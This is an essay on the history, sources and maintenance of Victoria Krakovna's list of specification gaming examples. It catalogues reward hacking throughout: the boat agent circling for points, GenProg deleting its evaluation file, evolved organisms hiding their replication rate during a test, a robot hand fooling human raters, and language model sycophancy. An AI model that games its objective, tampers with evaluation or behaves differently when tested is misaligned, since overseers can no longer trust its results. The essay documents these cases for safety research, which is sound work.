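# Victoria Krakovna's list of specification gaming examples: origin, sources and maintenance

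## What is the list, and what does it count as specification gaming?

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies an AI system's stated objective without achieving what the designer intended. It arises because designers have to express their goal as something a computer can score, and a system can sometimes score highly without achieving that goal. Researchers have reported such cases since at least the 1980s. In April 2018, Victoria Krakovna collected a few dozen of them in a public spreadsheet, which people writing about AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend) now often cite.

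Krakovna is a research scientist on the AGI Safety & Alignment team at Google DeepMind, according to MATS's profile *Victoria Krakovna*. According to the speaker biography for Krakovna's Tufts University talk *Paradigms of AI alignment*, Krakovna earned a doctorate in statistics and machine learning at Harvard and helped found the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with technological risks. The biography describes Krakovna as "often best known" for the list.

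Krakovna launched the list on 2 April 2018 with a short post on a personal blog, *Specification gaming examples in AI* (2018), cross-posted to the discussion forum LessWrong. The post links to the spreadsheet, which then held 30 examples, and to a web form for submitting more. Other people had already collected cases, but in several separate lists. Krakovna aimed to merge these into a "master list" that would be a comprehensive and up-to-date resource for AI safety research and discussion.

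### The boat race

Most entries on the list come from one of two ways of building a system, and both depend on a score.

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. It observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the reward, which is calculated by a rule called the reward function. Over many attempts, the training algorithm adjusts the agent to maximize its total reward. In the usual set-up for old Atari video games, which *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) describes, the agent receives the pixels on the screen and the reward signal, and chooses joystick movements without being told what the game is about.

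An evolutionary algorithm copies candidate solutions, varies the copies at random and selects the ones that do best on a score called the fitness function, over many generations. The version that Chrabaszcz and colleagues ran on Atari games starts from a neural network with about 1.7 million random parameters. In each round the program makes 798 variants by adding noise to those parameters, has each variant play one episode, ranks the variants by points, and moves the parameters towards the best 50:

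$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \sigma \sum_{j=1}^{50} w_j \epsilon_j$$

Here $\theta_t$ stands for the parameters in round $t$, $\epsilon_j$ for the noise that produced the $j$-th best variant, $w_j$ for a weight that is larger for higher ranks, and $\sigma$ for the size of the mutations. The game affects this formula only through the ranking, so a variant that earns its points through a programming error influences the next generation as much as one that earns the same points by skill.

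The classic example in Krakovna's post is a reinforcement learning agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat racing game. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe the case in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). They wanted the agent to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. Clark and Amodei had assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing, so they included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

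The trained agent steered into an isolated lagoon and turned in a large circle, timing its movement to knock over the same three targets just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Its score was on average 20 percent higher than that of human players, and higher than a boat could get by completing the course normally.

If one circuit of the lagoon takes $T$ seconds and each of its three targets is worth $p$ points, circling earns $3p/T$ points per second for as long as the game goes on. A boat that races properly passes a limited number of targets and then finishes, so circling scores higher once the circuits are quick enough. A better learning algorithm only finds the loop sooner. The fires and collisions affected what the agent learned only to the extent that they reduced its score.

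A later DeepMind article, *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), attributes the boat race case to bad reward shaping. Reward shaping means adding intermediate rewards to guide an agent towards a goal it would rarely reach by chance. These rewards can change which behaviour is best overall unless they are "potential-based". Roughly, this means that every situation has a fixed value and the agent receives the change in value as it moves, so a boat that returns to its starting point has gained nothing. Targets that give rewards again on every lap break this rule. The rewards in another case on the list, a simulated bicycle from 1998, also broke it. Its designers rewarded progress towards a goal point but forgot to penalise moving away, and the agent rode in circles around the goal.

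The shaping account differs slightly from OpenAI's, in which the points for targets were the game's own score rather than something added to help the agent. In both accounts, the agent earns points by repeating the loop.

### Hacks and merely bad solutions

Krakovna counts a solution as specification gaming if it "literally satisfies the stated objective" but fails to solve the problem as the human designer intended. Her post limits the list to behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". A boat that steers badly and comes last fails to do what its designer wanted, but it doesn't belong on the list because it also scores badly.

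The Atari experiments of Chrabaszcz and colleagues contain both kinds. In the submarine game Seaquest, most of their runs got stuck on similar mediocre strategies. In Qbert, a game about hopping across platforms, one agent found a bug that kept the game from advancing to the second round. The platforms began to blink, and the agent gained close to a million points within the time limit. Scores varied widely. The best of three training runs averaged about 263,000 points over 30 test games, with a standard deviation of about 433,000, while the other two averaged roughly 16,700 and 5,100. Krakovna's list includes the Qbert bug but not the Seaquest strategies.

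Krakovna admits in the post that specification gaming is "a somewhat vague category", and some of the entries are borderline. Two third-party copies of the spreadsheet are available. The older, in a code repository under the title *Specification Gaming Examples*, dates from 2021 at the earliest. The later one includes cases from 2023 and is on a page confusingly headed *Goal Misgeneralisation*. Both include a simulated musculoskeletal model that learned to run by hopping and diving. Whether that is a hack or just an awkward way of running depends on how much the designers cared about a human gait. The older copy also includes an agent that made a key reappear in the game Montezuma's Revenge, with a note that this may be an intentional feature.

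The definition is hard to apply because it depends on what a designer intended, and the designer may not have intended anything very precise. In the later copy of the list, the intended goal for Qbert is to play "within the game rules", but Chrabaszcz and colleagues count the discovery of bugs and the unprecedented scores that followed among their paper's contributions. They were comparing search algorithms, and for that purpose finding an unknown exploit is a success. Krakovna and colleagues accept in their 2020 article that when a game serves as a benchmark for algorithms, it doesn't matter whether the agent used a loophole. They also place surprising solutions on a spectrum, from a robot arm that flips a Lego block it should have stacked to Move 37 of the Go program AlphaGo, and concede that they have no objective way to tell the two kinds apart. An entry on the list therefore records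 a judgement about purpose as well as a fact about behaviour. Hardly anyone would dispute that judgement for the boat race, though one could for the odd running gaits.

### Neighbouring failures

Dataset bias is an accidental regularity in training data that lets a model score well without learning the intended feature. The older copy of the list includes an example titled "Data order - mushrooms". Researchers evolved neural networks to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones, but presented the two kinds in alternating order. The networks learned the alternation and nothing about the images. Accuracy was a sensible thing to score, and the flaw was in how the researchers ordered the data, though the example might still fit the letter of Krakovna's definition because the networks got the answers right without learning to tell the mushrooms apart.

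The later copy has no mushroom entry, but it keeps a similar-looking case in which a genetic algorithm for classifying images inferred the labels from where the files were stored on the hard drive. Treating the two cases differently is defensible, because the second program exploited the machine it ran on and not just a pattern in the order of the examples, but the distinction is slight.

The list covers both reward gaming and reward tampering. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) treats these as two kinds of reward hacking, its term for getting more reward than intended through loopholes. In reward gaming, the agent exploits a mistake in the reward function, while in reward tampering it interferes with the process that computes the reward. In a comment for LessWrong's review of 2018 posts, Krakovna wrote that the list was useful for thinking about this division. The boat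 race is reward gaming, since the designers chose the wrong score. Krakovna counts the Qbert bug as reward tampering because the fault lay in how the reward was implemented. Krakovna describes reward gaming as gaming the design specification and reward tampering as gaming the implementation specification, so both count as specification gaming.

It isn't obvious that Qbert counts as tampering, because the agent reached a state in which the game misbehaved just by playing and never altered the scoring code. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses a narrower notion of tampering, in which the agent has to influence the implemented reward function itself. Krakovna noted in the same comment that there were no real examples yet of an agent gaining control of its reward channel, and that this seemed "qualitatively different" from exploiting bugs. By 2020 Krakovna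 and colleagues were treating simulator bugs as cases of false assumptions by designers, and reward tampering as a separate problem in which agents manipulate the stored objective.

GenProg, a program that repairs other programs by evolutionary search, is probably the entry closest to the narrow sense. Its evaluation compared a repaired program's output with the correct output in a text file. GenProg found a solution that deleted the file and output nothing. Deleting the file changed the data the evaluation relied on, which the Qbert agent never did.

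Goal misgeneralisation falls outside the list. In these cases the training objective rewards only the intended behaviour, but the system still learns an unintended goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), which Krakovna co-authored, takes its main example from a simulated 3D world where an agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from episode to episode. The agent received positive reward for each correct sphere and negative reward for each wrong one. During training it shared the world with an expert bot that knew the order, and it learned to follow the bot. The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed the anti-expert just as skilfully and accumulated more and more negative reward, although it could observe its own past reward and might have explored instead.

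For comparison, Shah and colleagues flipped the agent's view upside down, and the agent got stuck in one place. They count this as a loss of capability because the agent was no longer doing anything coherent.

Goal misgeneralisation differs from specification gaming in how the bad behaviour scores under the designer's own rule. Circling the lagoon earned more points than racing, so it was specification gaming. The agent that followed the anti-expert lost points under a reward function that was already right, so this was goal misgeneralisation, and changing the reward function would not have helped. More varied training might have helped, since in another of the paper's experiments, longer training episodes that exposed the agent to more situations removed the problem.

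*How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, a post of 7 October 2022 by Shah, Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind, announced a separate public spreadsheet for goal misgeneralisation and invited readers to submit examples. The header of the older copy of Krakovna's list links to the spreadsheet as a related collection.

### The dispute over the word "gaming"

Longterm Wiki's *specification gaming examples database* preserves the blog post as it stood in March 2026 and the start of the discussion below it. The first commenter objects that "gaming" and "hack" suggest a system that knows what the user wants and chooses to violate it by following the specification literally.

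The objection seems fair for the early entries, because nothing in them suggests that the system knew what its designers intended. The boat agent had no information about finishing races to disregard, and the search that produced the Qbert agent used only noise and points. Krakovna's post attributes the behaviour to a "poorly specified" objective. The 2020 article more explicitly blames misspecification of the task "rather than any flaw in the RL algorithm".

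Descriptions of specification gaming still tend to attribute intent to the system. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which Krakovna's post links to for the phrase "hacking the reward function", describes a learning system as having "an adversarial relationship with its reward function", though only "in some sense". Some of the list's entries also imply intent. In the older copy, a robot hand "pretends to grasp an object" in order "to trick the human evaluator". In fact, people rewarded video clips in which the hand appeared to hold the object, and it could appear to do so just by hovering between the object and the camera.

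The definition doesn't need any of this language. It refers to a stated objective and a designer's intent, but not to what the system knows. The commenter's complaint therefore applies to the name and some of the descriptions, and the boat race and the Qbert bug still count as specification gaming.

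## Which earlier collections did the examples come from?

The opening words of Krakovna's launch post, which Longterm Wiki preserves, link to three existing lists. They are a section of an essay about a false story in AI folklore, part of a blog post on the failures of deep reinforcement learning, and a paper of anecdotes about evolutionary algorithms. Krakovna also thanked the AI researcher Catherine Olsson in the post and later named her among the people whose lists the spreadsheet draws on, but no published version of Olsson's list seems to exist. The spreadsheet's credit column also includes a LessWrong post by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong. Together these five sources account for 28 of the 62 entries in the older copy, *Specification Gaming Examples*.

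### From the tank story to wrong objectives

Armstrong's post, *Examples of AI's behaving badly*, is probably the oldest of the five. It lists six cases with hardly any commentary. In one, a program playing Tetris pauses the game so it never loses. Another comes from Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that invented its own rules of thumb and scored their worth. Lenat noticed that the score of one useless new rule kept rising. The rule looked up the most valuable concepts in the program and entered its own name as their creator.

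Readers added more cases in the comments, including a school timetabling program that had to minimise students' trips between two buildings a kilometre apart. The user had entered the distances between rooms but forgotten the cafeteria. The program treated the cafeteria as zero metres from everywhere, routed the students through it, and produced a timetable with no trips at all.

The older copy of the spreadsheet contains five of Armstrong's six cases. The missing one is a program that classified people's gender from photographs of their irises and may have relied on mascara. One commenter had objected that this was dataset bias, not misbehaviour. The mascara research dates from 2017, so Armstrong wrote or revised the post that year or later.

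Other commenters brought up a much better-known story about dataset bias, in which the US military trains a neural network to find tanks in photographs and later discovers that the network has only learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. When they asked each other for a source, the best anyone could offer was a video of the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky telling the story without names or dates.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen looked for the source more thoroughly in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, and concluded that the events probably never happened. The essay collects written versions going back to 1992. They differ on the decade, the army, whether the photographs were taken from the air or the ground, and whether the giveaway was clouds, shadows or how the film was developed. The versions that cite a source cite only other recent retellings, and the citations go no further back.

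Gwern's best guess is that the story began with a question from the audience. In 2013, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled attending a talk on tank detection about half a century earlier, where he suggested that the network was only separating a bright picture from a dim one. Nobody seems to have confirmed that he was right. The research that best fits his memory, by Laveen Kanal and Neal Randall, removed overall brightness from its photographs, so it probably couldn't have failed that way.

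Gwern accepts that dataset bias exists. In one case, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich had students photograph insects in alcohol one class at a time, and the classifier learned to tell the classes apart by the pattern of bubbles, which differed from day to day. But Gwern considers a wrong objective the more serious problem. When a system fails in use because of biased data, its errors can serve as new training examples. If the reward function is wrong, a better algorithm pursues the wrong objective more effectively, and more data doesn't help.

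The point about better algorithms seems right, and the boat race illustrates it. The point about data is too strong when a trained model provides the reward. In one example from the older copy of the spreadsheet, a robot arm had to push an object onto a marker, and its reward came from an image classifier. The arm learned to move in a peculiar way that the classifier scored as certain success, because the classifier's training data included no failures of that kind. Adding more examples of failure might well have fixed this. Gwern also asserts that badly chosen objectives are far more common than serious dataset bias, but gives no count of either.

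The essay includes an "Alternative Examples" section because, on this argument, people who tell cautionary tales should tell true ones about the larger danger. Gwern knew of no comprehensive list apart from the paper on evolutionary algorithms, so he asked readers for suggestions and gathered whatever turned up. The result is broader than Krakovna's list. It includes 1940s research on finding the cheapest nutritious diet without regard to taste, dolphins that were rewarded for finding trash and learned to manufacture it, and a plan for a Mars mission that maximised the crew's total days of survival by killing two thirds of them. None of these is in the older copy of the spreadsheet.

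Gwern kept adding cases after Krakovna launched her list in April 2018, and she kept using them. Four of the ten entries that credit Gwern cite papers from 2019. In one, an agent playing Elevator Action stayed on the first floor and killed the same enemy over and over. In another, a bug let a robot keep a wall sensor active without stacking the blocks that were supposed to reach it. A third describes the tricks of hide-and-seek agents, which climbed onto boxes and "surfed" them into their opponents' shelters. The last describes a text generator whose programmers accidentally reversed the sign of its reward. The same mistake reversed a penalty that would otherwise have turned the output into gibberish, so the model produced fluent obscenities while the developers slept.

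### Irpan's complaint about reward design

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (Irpan, 2018) includes some of the same cases. Irpan, who worked on reinforcement learning for robots, had the more practical aim of letting newcomers know how often it fails. The essay appeared on 14 February 2018, about seven weeks before Krakovna's list.

Irpan argues that a designer has to choose between two unsatisfactory kinds of reward. A sparse reward, given only for completing the task, is hard to get wrong, but an agent that starts by acting at random may never receive it. A shaped reward avoids this problem but can lead the agent to do something other than the task. Irpan found OpenAI's boat race post annoyingly obvious when it came out, but later couldn't find a more compelling video of a badly specified reward.

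In the Lego example, a simulated arm had to pick up a red block and stack it on a blue one. For the first lifting motion, the researchers based the reward on the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm learned to tip the block over, which raised that face without lifting the block. Rewarding only a finished stack would have removed the loophole, but according to the original paper, which Gwern quotes, the arm couldn't learn the full task from that reward alone.

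Irpan also reports three anecdotes heard from other researchers. In one, a simulated hand had to hammer in a nail, and its reward depended on how far the nail went in. The hand punched the nail with its own limbs. When the researchers added a reward for picking up the hammer, the hand picked it up and threw it at the nail. Irpan admits that these accounts are second-hand and that no video was available.

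The older copy of the spreadsheet has none of the three, though Gwern's page quotes them in full. They may be missing because they are weakly sourced, but Krakovna didn't exclude hearsay altogether. The list includes a soccer robot that earned reward for touching the ball and learned to vibrate against it. That story is also hearsay, since Stuart Russell heard it from David Andre and Astro Teller, who trained the robot, but the list cites a paper that readers can look up, *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999).

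Irpan considers reward hacking the exception and thinks agents much more often settle on a poor strategy because they explored too little, even though the reward was fine. One example is a simulated two-legged robot, rewarded for forward speed, that ended up wriggling along on its back. Irpan guesses that it first found falling forward better than standing still, then learned that a backflip earned slightly more, and then found wriggling easier than getting up to run. Krakovna's definition excludes this kind of failure, so her list doesn't show what share of reinforcement learning failures are specification gaming.

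### Anecdotes from digital evolution

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) is the largest source and the closest to the original experiments. It collects stories from researchers who run evolutionary processes on computers. The organisers sent an open call to the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose 32 anecdotes. Everyone behind a chosen submission became a co-author, which gave the paper 53 authors. It first appeared in March 2018, just before Krakovna launched her list, and was published in the journal *Artificial Life* in spring 2020.

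Lehman and colleagues wanted to publish the stories because researchers had mostly passed them on by word of mouth. When an evolutionary algorithm exploits a bug, researchers usually fix the bug, rerun the experiment and publish only the final version. The tank story shows what can happen to an anecdote that nobody writes down. Lehman and colleagues call their collection fact-checked, and the main safeguard seems to be that the experimenters themselves are coauthors.

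The paper sorts its anecdotes into four categories:

- misspecified fitness functions, where researchers asked for something other than what they thought they were asking for;
- unintended debugging, where the algorithm exploited an unknown bug in software or hardware;
- exceeded expectations, where it found a legitimate solution that the researchers hadn't thought of or had thought impossible;
- convergence with biology, where the outcome resembled something in nature.

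According to the older copy's credits, Krakovna took seven entries from each of the first two categories and none from the others. This selection fits the definition of specification gaming well. In one case of exceeded expectations, researchers searched for a six-legged robot's fastest gait at every combination of how often each foot touched the ground, including zero for all six, which they assumed was impossible. The simulated robot flipped over and walked on its elbows, which was surprising but was what they had asked for. Cases of convergence with biology often have no stated objective to game. For example, in Tierra, a system in which self-copying programs compete for computing resources, parasites evolved that ran their neighbours' copying code instead of carrying their own.

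Lehman and colleagues and the spreadsheet classify one entry differently. Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip to distinguish two audio tones, and after 5,000 generations it did so perfectly. It also depended on parts of the chip that weren't connected to the rest of the circuit. Lehman and colleagues discuss it among the legitimate solutions. The spreadsheet, which credits the example to Irpan, lists it as specification gaming because the circuit exploited peculiarities of the hardware. Both readings are reasonable. The circuit did its job, but it worked perfectly only within about ten degrees of room temperature, the range it had experienced while evolving, and a designer would presumably have wanted it to work over a wider range.

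#### GenProg

Three of the paper's stories come from GenProg, the program-repair system that deleted its evaluation file. GenProg makes variants of a faulty program and measures each one's fitness by the number of tests it passes.

In one evaluation, the faulty program was supposed to sort numbers, and the tests checked only whether the output was in order. For an output $x_1, \dots, x_n$, that means

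$$x_i \le x_{i+1} \quad \text{for every } i \text{ from } 1 \text{ to } n-1.$$

GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed the tests for sorted output because an empty list has nothing out of order. The tests should also have required the output to contain the same numbers as the input. A human programmer would take this for granted, and Lehman and colleagues blame the failure on tests written with human programmers in mind.

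The file deletion had a side effect that isn't recorded in the spreadsheet. After several generations, many variants got perfect scores at once. One variant had deleted the target files when it ran, and with those files missing, every other variant also got a perfect score, so the fitness function could no longer separate good repairs from bad ones.

The remaining GenProg story isn't in the older copy. Researchers had limited each program's processor time, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever, because sleeping uses none. In all three cases, the researchers eventually got working repairs by changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviour.

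#### The organisms that "played dead"

Charles Ofria was studying how self-copying programs cope with high mutation rates. Programs that performed certain tasks ran faster and so copied themselves faster. Ofria wanted to remove that advantage so he could study only resistance to harmful mutations. The system paused at every mutation, moved the mutant to an isolated test environment and measured how fast it copied itself there. It eliminated any mutant that was faster than its parent.

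Copying rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always gave the organisms the same inputs. Some had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs, so they seemed harmless in the test and copied quickly everywhere else.

Ofria then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the normal environment. This helped, but copying rates kept rising because organisms evolved to perform the useful tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50 percent chance of passing the test, and could benefit from the task afterwards. Ofria solved the problem by dropping the separate test and instead tracking copying rates along each line of descent, eliminating any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

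This looks more like deception than almost anything else on the list, but the organisms didn't need to know about the test. Mutants that copied quickly during the test died, so the survivors that left descendants were those that happened to stop copying. The spreadsheet lists a 2001 paper on high mutation rates as the original source. Lehman and colleagues cite that paper for the research in general, so the anecdote may have first appeared in their collection.

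Lehman and colleagues write that digital evolution probably surprises people most often through a gap between what researchers meant to select for and what they actually selected for. This is compatible with Irpan's view that reward hacking is the exception, because Lehman and colleagues are ranking kinds of surprise and Irpan is comparing kinds of failure. The 32 stories don't show how often such gaps occur, because the organisers picked them as a "greatest hits" collection. The organisers suggest surveying researchers to find out how common such surprises are.

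### Counting the credits

The table shows how many entries in the older copy are credited to each source. An entry credited to more than one source counts once for each.

| Source | Sole credit | Joint credit | Blank credit, but cited as the original source | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lehman and colleagues | 6 | 6 | 2 | 14 |
| Gwern | 8 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Irpan | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Olsson | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
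| Armstrong | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The totals add up to 30, but they cover 28 entries because Olsson shares one with Gwern and another with Armstrong. Most of the other 34 entries credit individuals or anonymous submissions through the web form.

These figures probably understate what the earlier collections contributed, because the credit column is better evidence of whom Krakovna thanked than of who found a case first. Eight entries, including the boat race, have no credit. Two of them are the anecdotes that cite Lehman and colleagues as their original source, and five of the other six also appear on Gwern's page. Krakovna may have found those five there or may have known them already. Armstrong's contribution is also unclear, because three of the five cases that his post shares with the spreadsheet are credited to someone else or to no one.

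### What changed in the retelling

Some details changed as the cases moved from one collection to another. For example, the older copy describes the mushroom case as a classification task. In the account by Lehman and colleagues, the networks had to learn during their lifetimes which of several objects were safe to eat, and a mushroom is just an example of a poisonous one. The evolved networks instead exploited the alternating order of the objects by predicting the opposite of their last result. The spreadsheet still mentions the alternating order, but the experiment is hard to recognise from its description.

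The bicycle example goes back to Randløv and Alstrøm's 1998 paper, *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, in which an agent had to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a particular place. In Armstrong's post, the agent learns to ride in tiny circles near the start, but on Gwern's page it circles the goal "in a physically stable loop". The spreadsheet repeats Gwern's description word for word and credits Gwern, so the entry may not draw on Armstrong's version at all.

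The two versions can't both be right about where the circles were, and the reward rule favours Armstrong's. Suppose that the agent earns $c$ points for every metre it gets closer to the goal and loses nothing for moving away. If it rides in a circle of radius $r$ whose centre is $D$ metres from the goal, its distance from the goal varies between $|D - r|$ and $D + r$. In each lap it therefore earns

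$$c\,\big[(D + r) - |D - r|\big] = 2c \min(D, r).$$

The bicycle earns $2cr$ points per lap for riding in a small circle near the start. If the circle is centred on the goal, $D = 0$ and the bicycle earns nothing for progress, because it never gets closer. It might still earn reward for staying upright, but that would give it no reason to circle the goal rather than any other point.

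## How is the spreadsheet organised, and how are entries chosen and revised?

Krakovna chose and edited the examples on the list, but other people found most of them and wrote the first summaries. In her comment for LessWrong's review of 2018 posts, she credited that "hard work" to the people behind the earlier collections and to readers who sent in cases.

### From web form to spreadsheet

Anyone can propose an example through a Google form. Krakovna then decides whether it is specification gaming or just a surprising behaviour or solution. She puts accepted examples into the list's common format and clarifies or shortens their summaries if needed. The "Source / Credit" column in the older copy, *Specification Gaming Examples*, names whoever supplied each example.

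Four entries in that copy credit an anonymous form submission. One describes an artificial life simulation that charged no energy for giving birth, in which a species evolved that mostly sat still, mated and ate its children. A few researchers supplied cases from their own work. Peter Vamplew, for example, contributed an entry about a Lego robot that could turn left, turn right or move forward, and earned reward for staying on a track. The robot avoided a curve by alternating left and right turns to reverse along the straight section.

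Some of the contributors were Krakovna's colleagues. Jan Leike has five credits, and Matthew Rahtz and Ramana Kumar have one each. All three co-wrote the 2020 DeepMind article with her. The credit column doesn't show whether they submitted their examples through the form or told her about them directly.

Krakovna estimated in the review comment that she had spent around 10 hours creating and maintaining the list, which had about 50 examples by then. That is about 12 minutes per example, enough to judge a summary and tidy it up, but probably not to check many of them against the original papers. This may be why the doubtful detail about the bicycle circling its goal ended up in the list.

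### The attention of November 2018

The list had been online for seven months when it suddenly became popular, after Jim Crawford, creator of the Frog Fractions puzzle games, and other developers and journalists shared it on Twitter, according to Kotaku's *AIs Are Getting Better At Playing Video Games...By Cheating*. Around 9 November, a research engineer at MIT recommended the spreadsheet in *AI and safety* (2018), a thread on a mailing list for system safety engineers. Jason Kottke quoted several entries in *How AI Agents Cheat*, a post on a popular blog, and Boing Boing picked up the story from there. Hackaday's *The Naughty AIs That Gamed The System* also covered it.

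By 10 November someone had posted the list to LessWrong again, apparently without noticing that Krakovna had cross-posted it in April. Krakovna commented there that the attention had brought in a number of new submissions and that it was a good time to look at the latest version.

### How many entries?

| Date | Entries | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | 30 | Krakovna's figure for the launch |
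| By about January 2020 | about 50 | The original 30 plus 20 that Krakovna said had come through the form |
| 21 April 2020 | around 60 | Krakovna and colleagues' DeepMind article |
| Probably between October 2022 and September 2023 | 62 | A count of the older copy |
| Probably after 5 September 2023 | 69 | A count of the later copy |

According to the links below Krakovna's cross-post, LessWrong announced the results of its review on 24 January 2020, so she presumably wrote the comment with the second figure shortly before then. The increase from about 50 to around 60 by April looks quick. Krakovna's figure of 20 covers only the examples submitted through the form, so she may have added others herself.

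Neither copy is dated, but their contents help narrow down when each was made. The older one links to the goal misgeneralisation spreadsheet, so it probably dates from after 7 October 2022, when DeepMind (2022) announced that spreadsheet. It has no entries about Microsoft's Bing chatbot, but two were on the list by 5 September 2023, when a forum user, rosehadshar (2023), quoted them in a comment in *Strongest real-world examples supporting AI risk claims?*. The comment also quotes an entry about a Roomba robot vacuum cleaner. The later copy, *Goal Misgeneralisation*, has the Bing entries but not the Roomba one, so it is probably more recent than the comment.

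Going by these dates, the list doubled in its first two years and then almost stopped growing until 2023. Only one of the 62 entries in the older copy cites a source from after 2019. In that 2021 case, an agent that was supposed to make a simulated cheetah run forward as fast as possible instead exploited a numerical overflow in the simulator.

### One entry in two layouts

The older copy has columns for a title, a description, a video or image, the authors, the original source and the credit, with links for the last two. Everything about the behaviour is in the description. The description of the Lego stacking case is two sentences long and specifies that the arm earned its reward for getting the red block's bottom face above a certain height. The entry lists Popov and colleagues (2017) as the authors and credits Irpan.

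The later copy labels the same case "Reinforcement learning" and splits the description into three parts:

- intended goal: stack a red block on top of a blue block;
- behaviour: the agent flips the red block instead of lifting it and placing it on the blue one;
- misspecified goal: maximise the height of the red block's bottom face.

In the March 2026 copy of her blog post on Longterm Wiki, Krakovna thanks Vamplew for his work on "more structured and informative descriptions". She doesn't mention him in the acknowledgements of the LessWrong cross-post, so he probably helped after the launch. She is probably referring to the three-part descriptions, though the post doesn't describe the change of layout.

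The spreadsheet puts the intended goal next to the misspecified goal, so a reader can see what the designers left out. In the Lego case, the misspecified goal leaves out the blue block and which way up the red block should be. Krakovna and colleagues explain that a fuller specification would have required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top face of the blue block. They add that it is easy to miss one of these criteria.

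The new wording also lost something. In the older description, the bottom face only had to pass a threshold. If $z$ is the height of that face above the table and $h$ is the threshold, the reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } z > h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Turning a block of height $\ell$ upside down raises its bottom face from 0 to $\ell$. If $h$ is less than $\ell$, flipping earns the full reward, and lifting the block any higher earns nothing extra. In the later copy, the agent has to *maximise* $z$, which would make flipping suboptimal because picking the block up would raise the face much further. Krakovna's definition excludes suboptimal solutions, so the older description better explains why flipping counts as a hack.

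#### What the three parts show in other entries

Separating the intended goal from the misspecified goal works well for simulator bugs. In one entry, simulated soft robots sank slightly into the floor between time steps, and the force that pushed them back out gave them extra energy. The entry gives the intended goal as maximising velocity and the misspecified goal as maximising velocity "in a physics simulator". Seven entries mention a physics simulator or physics model in the misspecified goal. In the Lego case the designers rewarded the wrong quantity, but in these entries the quantity was reasonable and the simulation that produced it was flawed. The old single description left readers to work out this difference.

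The restructuring also clarified at least one entry. In the older copy, a reimplementation of the Go program AlphaGo "learns to pass forever if passing is an allowed move", which sounds like a fact about Go. According to the later copy, the program was playing tic-tac-toe, passing was allowed, and the penalty for losing equalled the reward for winning. These details make the endless passing easier to understand, because a player that can always pass never has to risk losing.

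Other entries show that the third part, the misspecified goal, can be hard to fill in. For Galactica, a language model from Meta that invented scientific papers and sometimes attributed them to real authors, it is to assist scientists in writing papers, a purpose that no computer could score directly. For the computer opponents in the game Elite Dangerous, which started making overpowered weapons, it is "Play Elite Dangerous game". For the two Bing entries, it is to output the most likely next word. This offers a connection that rosehadshar couldn't see in the 2023 wording, whether or not it is convincing.

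#### The type labels

The labels for the type of system allow a rough count, which was harder with the older layout:

| Type of system in the later copy | Entries |
|---|---|
| Evolutionary and genetic algorithms, evolved creatures and organisms | 26 |
| Reinforcement learning | 24 |
| Language models | 7 |
| Reward modelling, where a model trained on human judgements supplies the reward | 5 |
| Everything else | 7 |

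The labels overlap, so these numbers are only a rough guide. "PlayFun", for instance, has three entries but names a single program that plays Nintendo games. An entry about pictures of tigers is under "Diffusion model", a kind of image generator, although its source is a paper about training such models with reinforcement learning.

#### Flaws in the later copy

The later copy is an imperfect reproduction of Krakovna's spreadsheet. It comes from a mirror of the code-hosting site GitHub, and whoever made it pasted the text of her blog post above the entries. From the "Football" entry onwards, the label "Misspecified Goal" is missing, though its text is usually still there. The last two entries have no stated goals. The entry titled "suffocation", which was about creatures that gained energy by suffocating themselves, now describes the child-eating species from a different simulation.

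The newer copy also has no credits or videos, and it lists Lehman as the author of the aircraft landing case. Lehman only retold it, and the older copy correctly lists Feldt. Some of these mistakes may have been in the spreadsheet, but others look like the copyist's. A column missing from the copy is therefore weak evidence that Krakovna removed it.

### What she added and changed

The later copy has nine entries that the older one doesn't. Six are about language models. Besides Galactica and the two Bing conversations, these are:

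- a summarising model that produced gibberish when its only objective was ROUGE, an automatic score based on overlap with a reference summary;
- language models that agreed more with a user's own views, under the title "Sycophancy";
- larger models, and models trained on human feedback, that more often said they would pursue dangerous subgoals such as gaining power.

One of the three new entries involves an image generator that produced a picture with the words "five tigers" in it instead of drawing five tigers. The other two involve a search program that proposed unrealistic molecules because they scored well in a simulation, and a simulated walker that moved at the right speed on one leg.

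Most of the nine come from 2022 or 2023, but the ROUGE paper dates from 2017 and the one-legged walker from 2021, so the list was evidently still gaining old cases as well as recent ones. The older copy had only one entry about a text generator, the one with the reversed reward. In the later copy, it is renamed "Negative sentiment" and listed among the language models.

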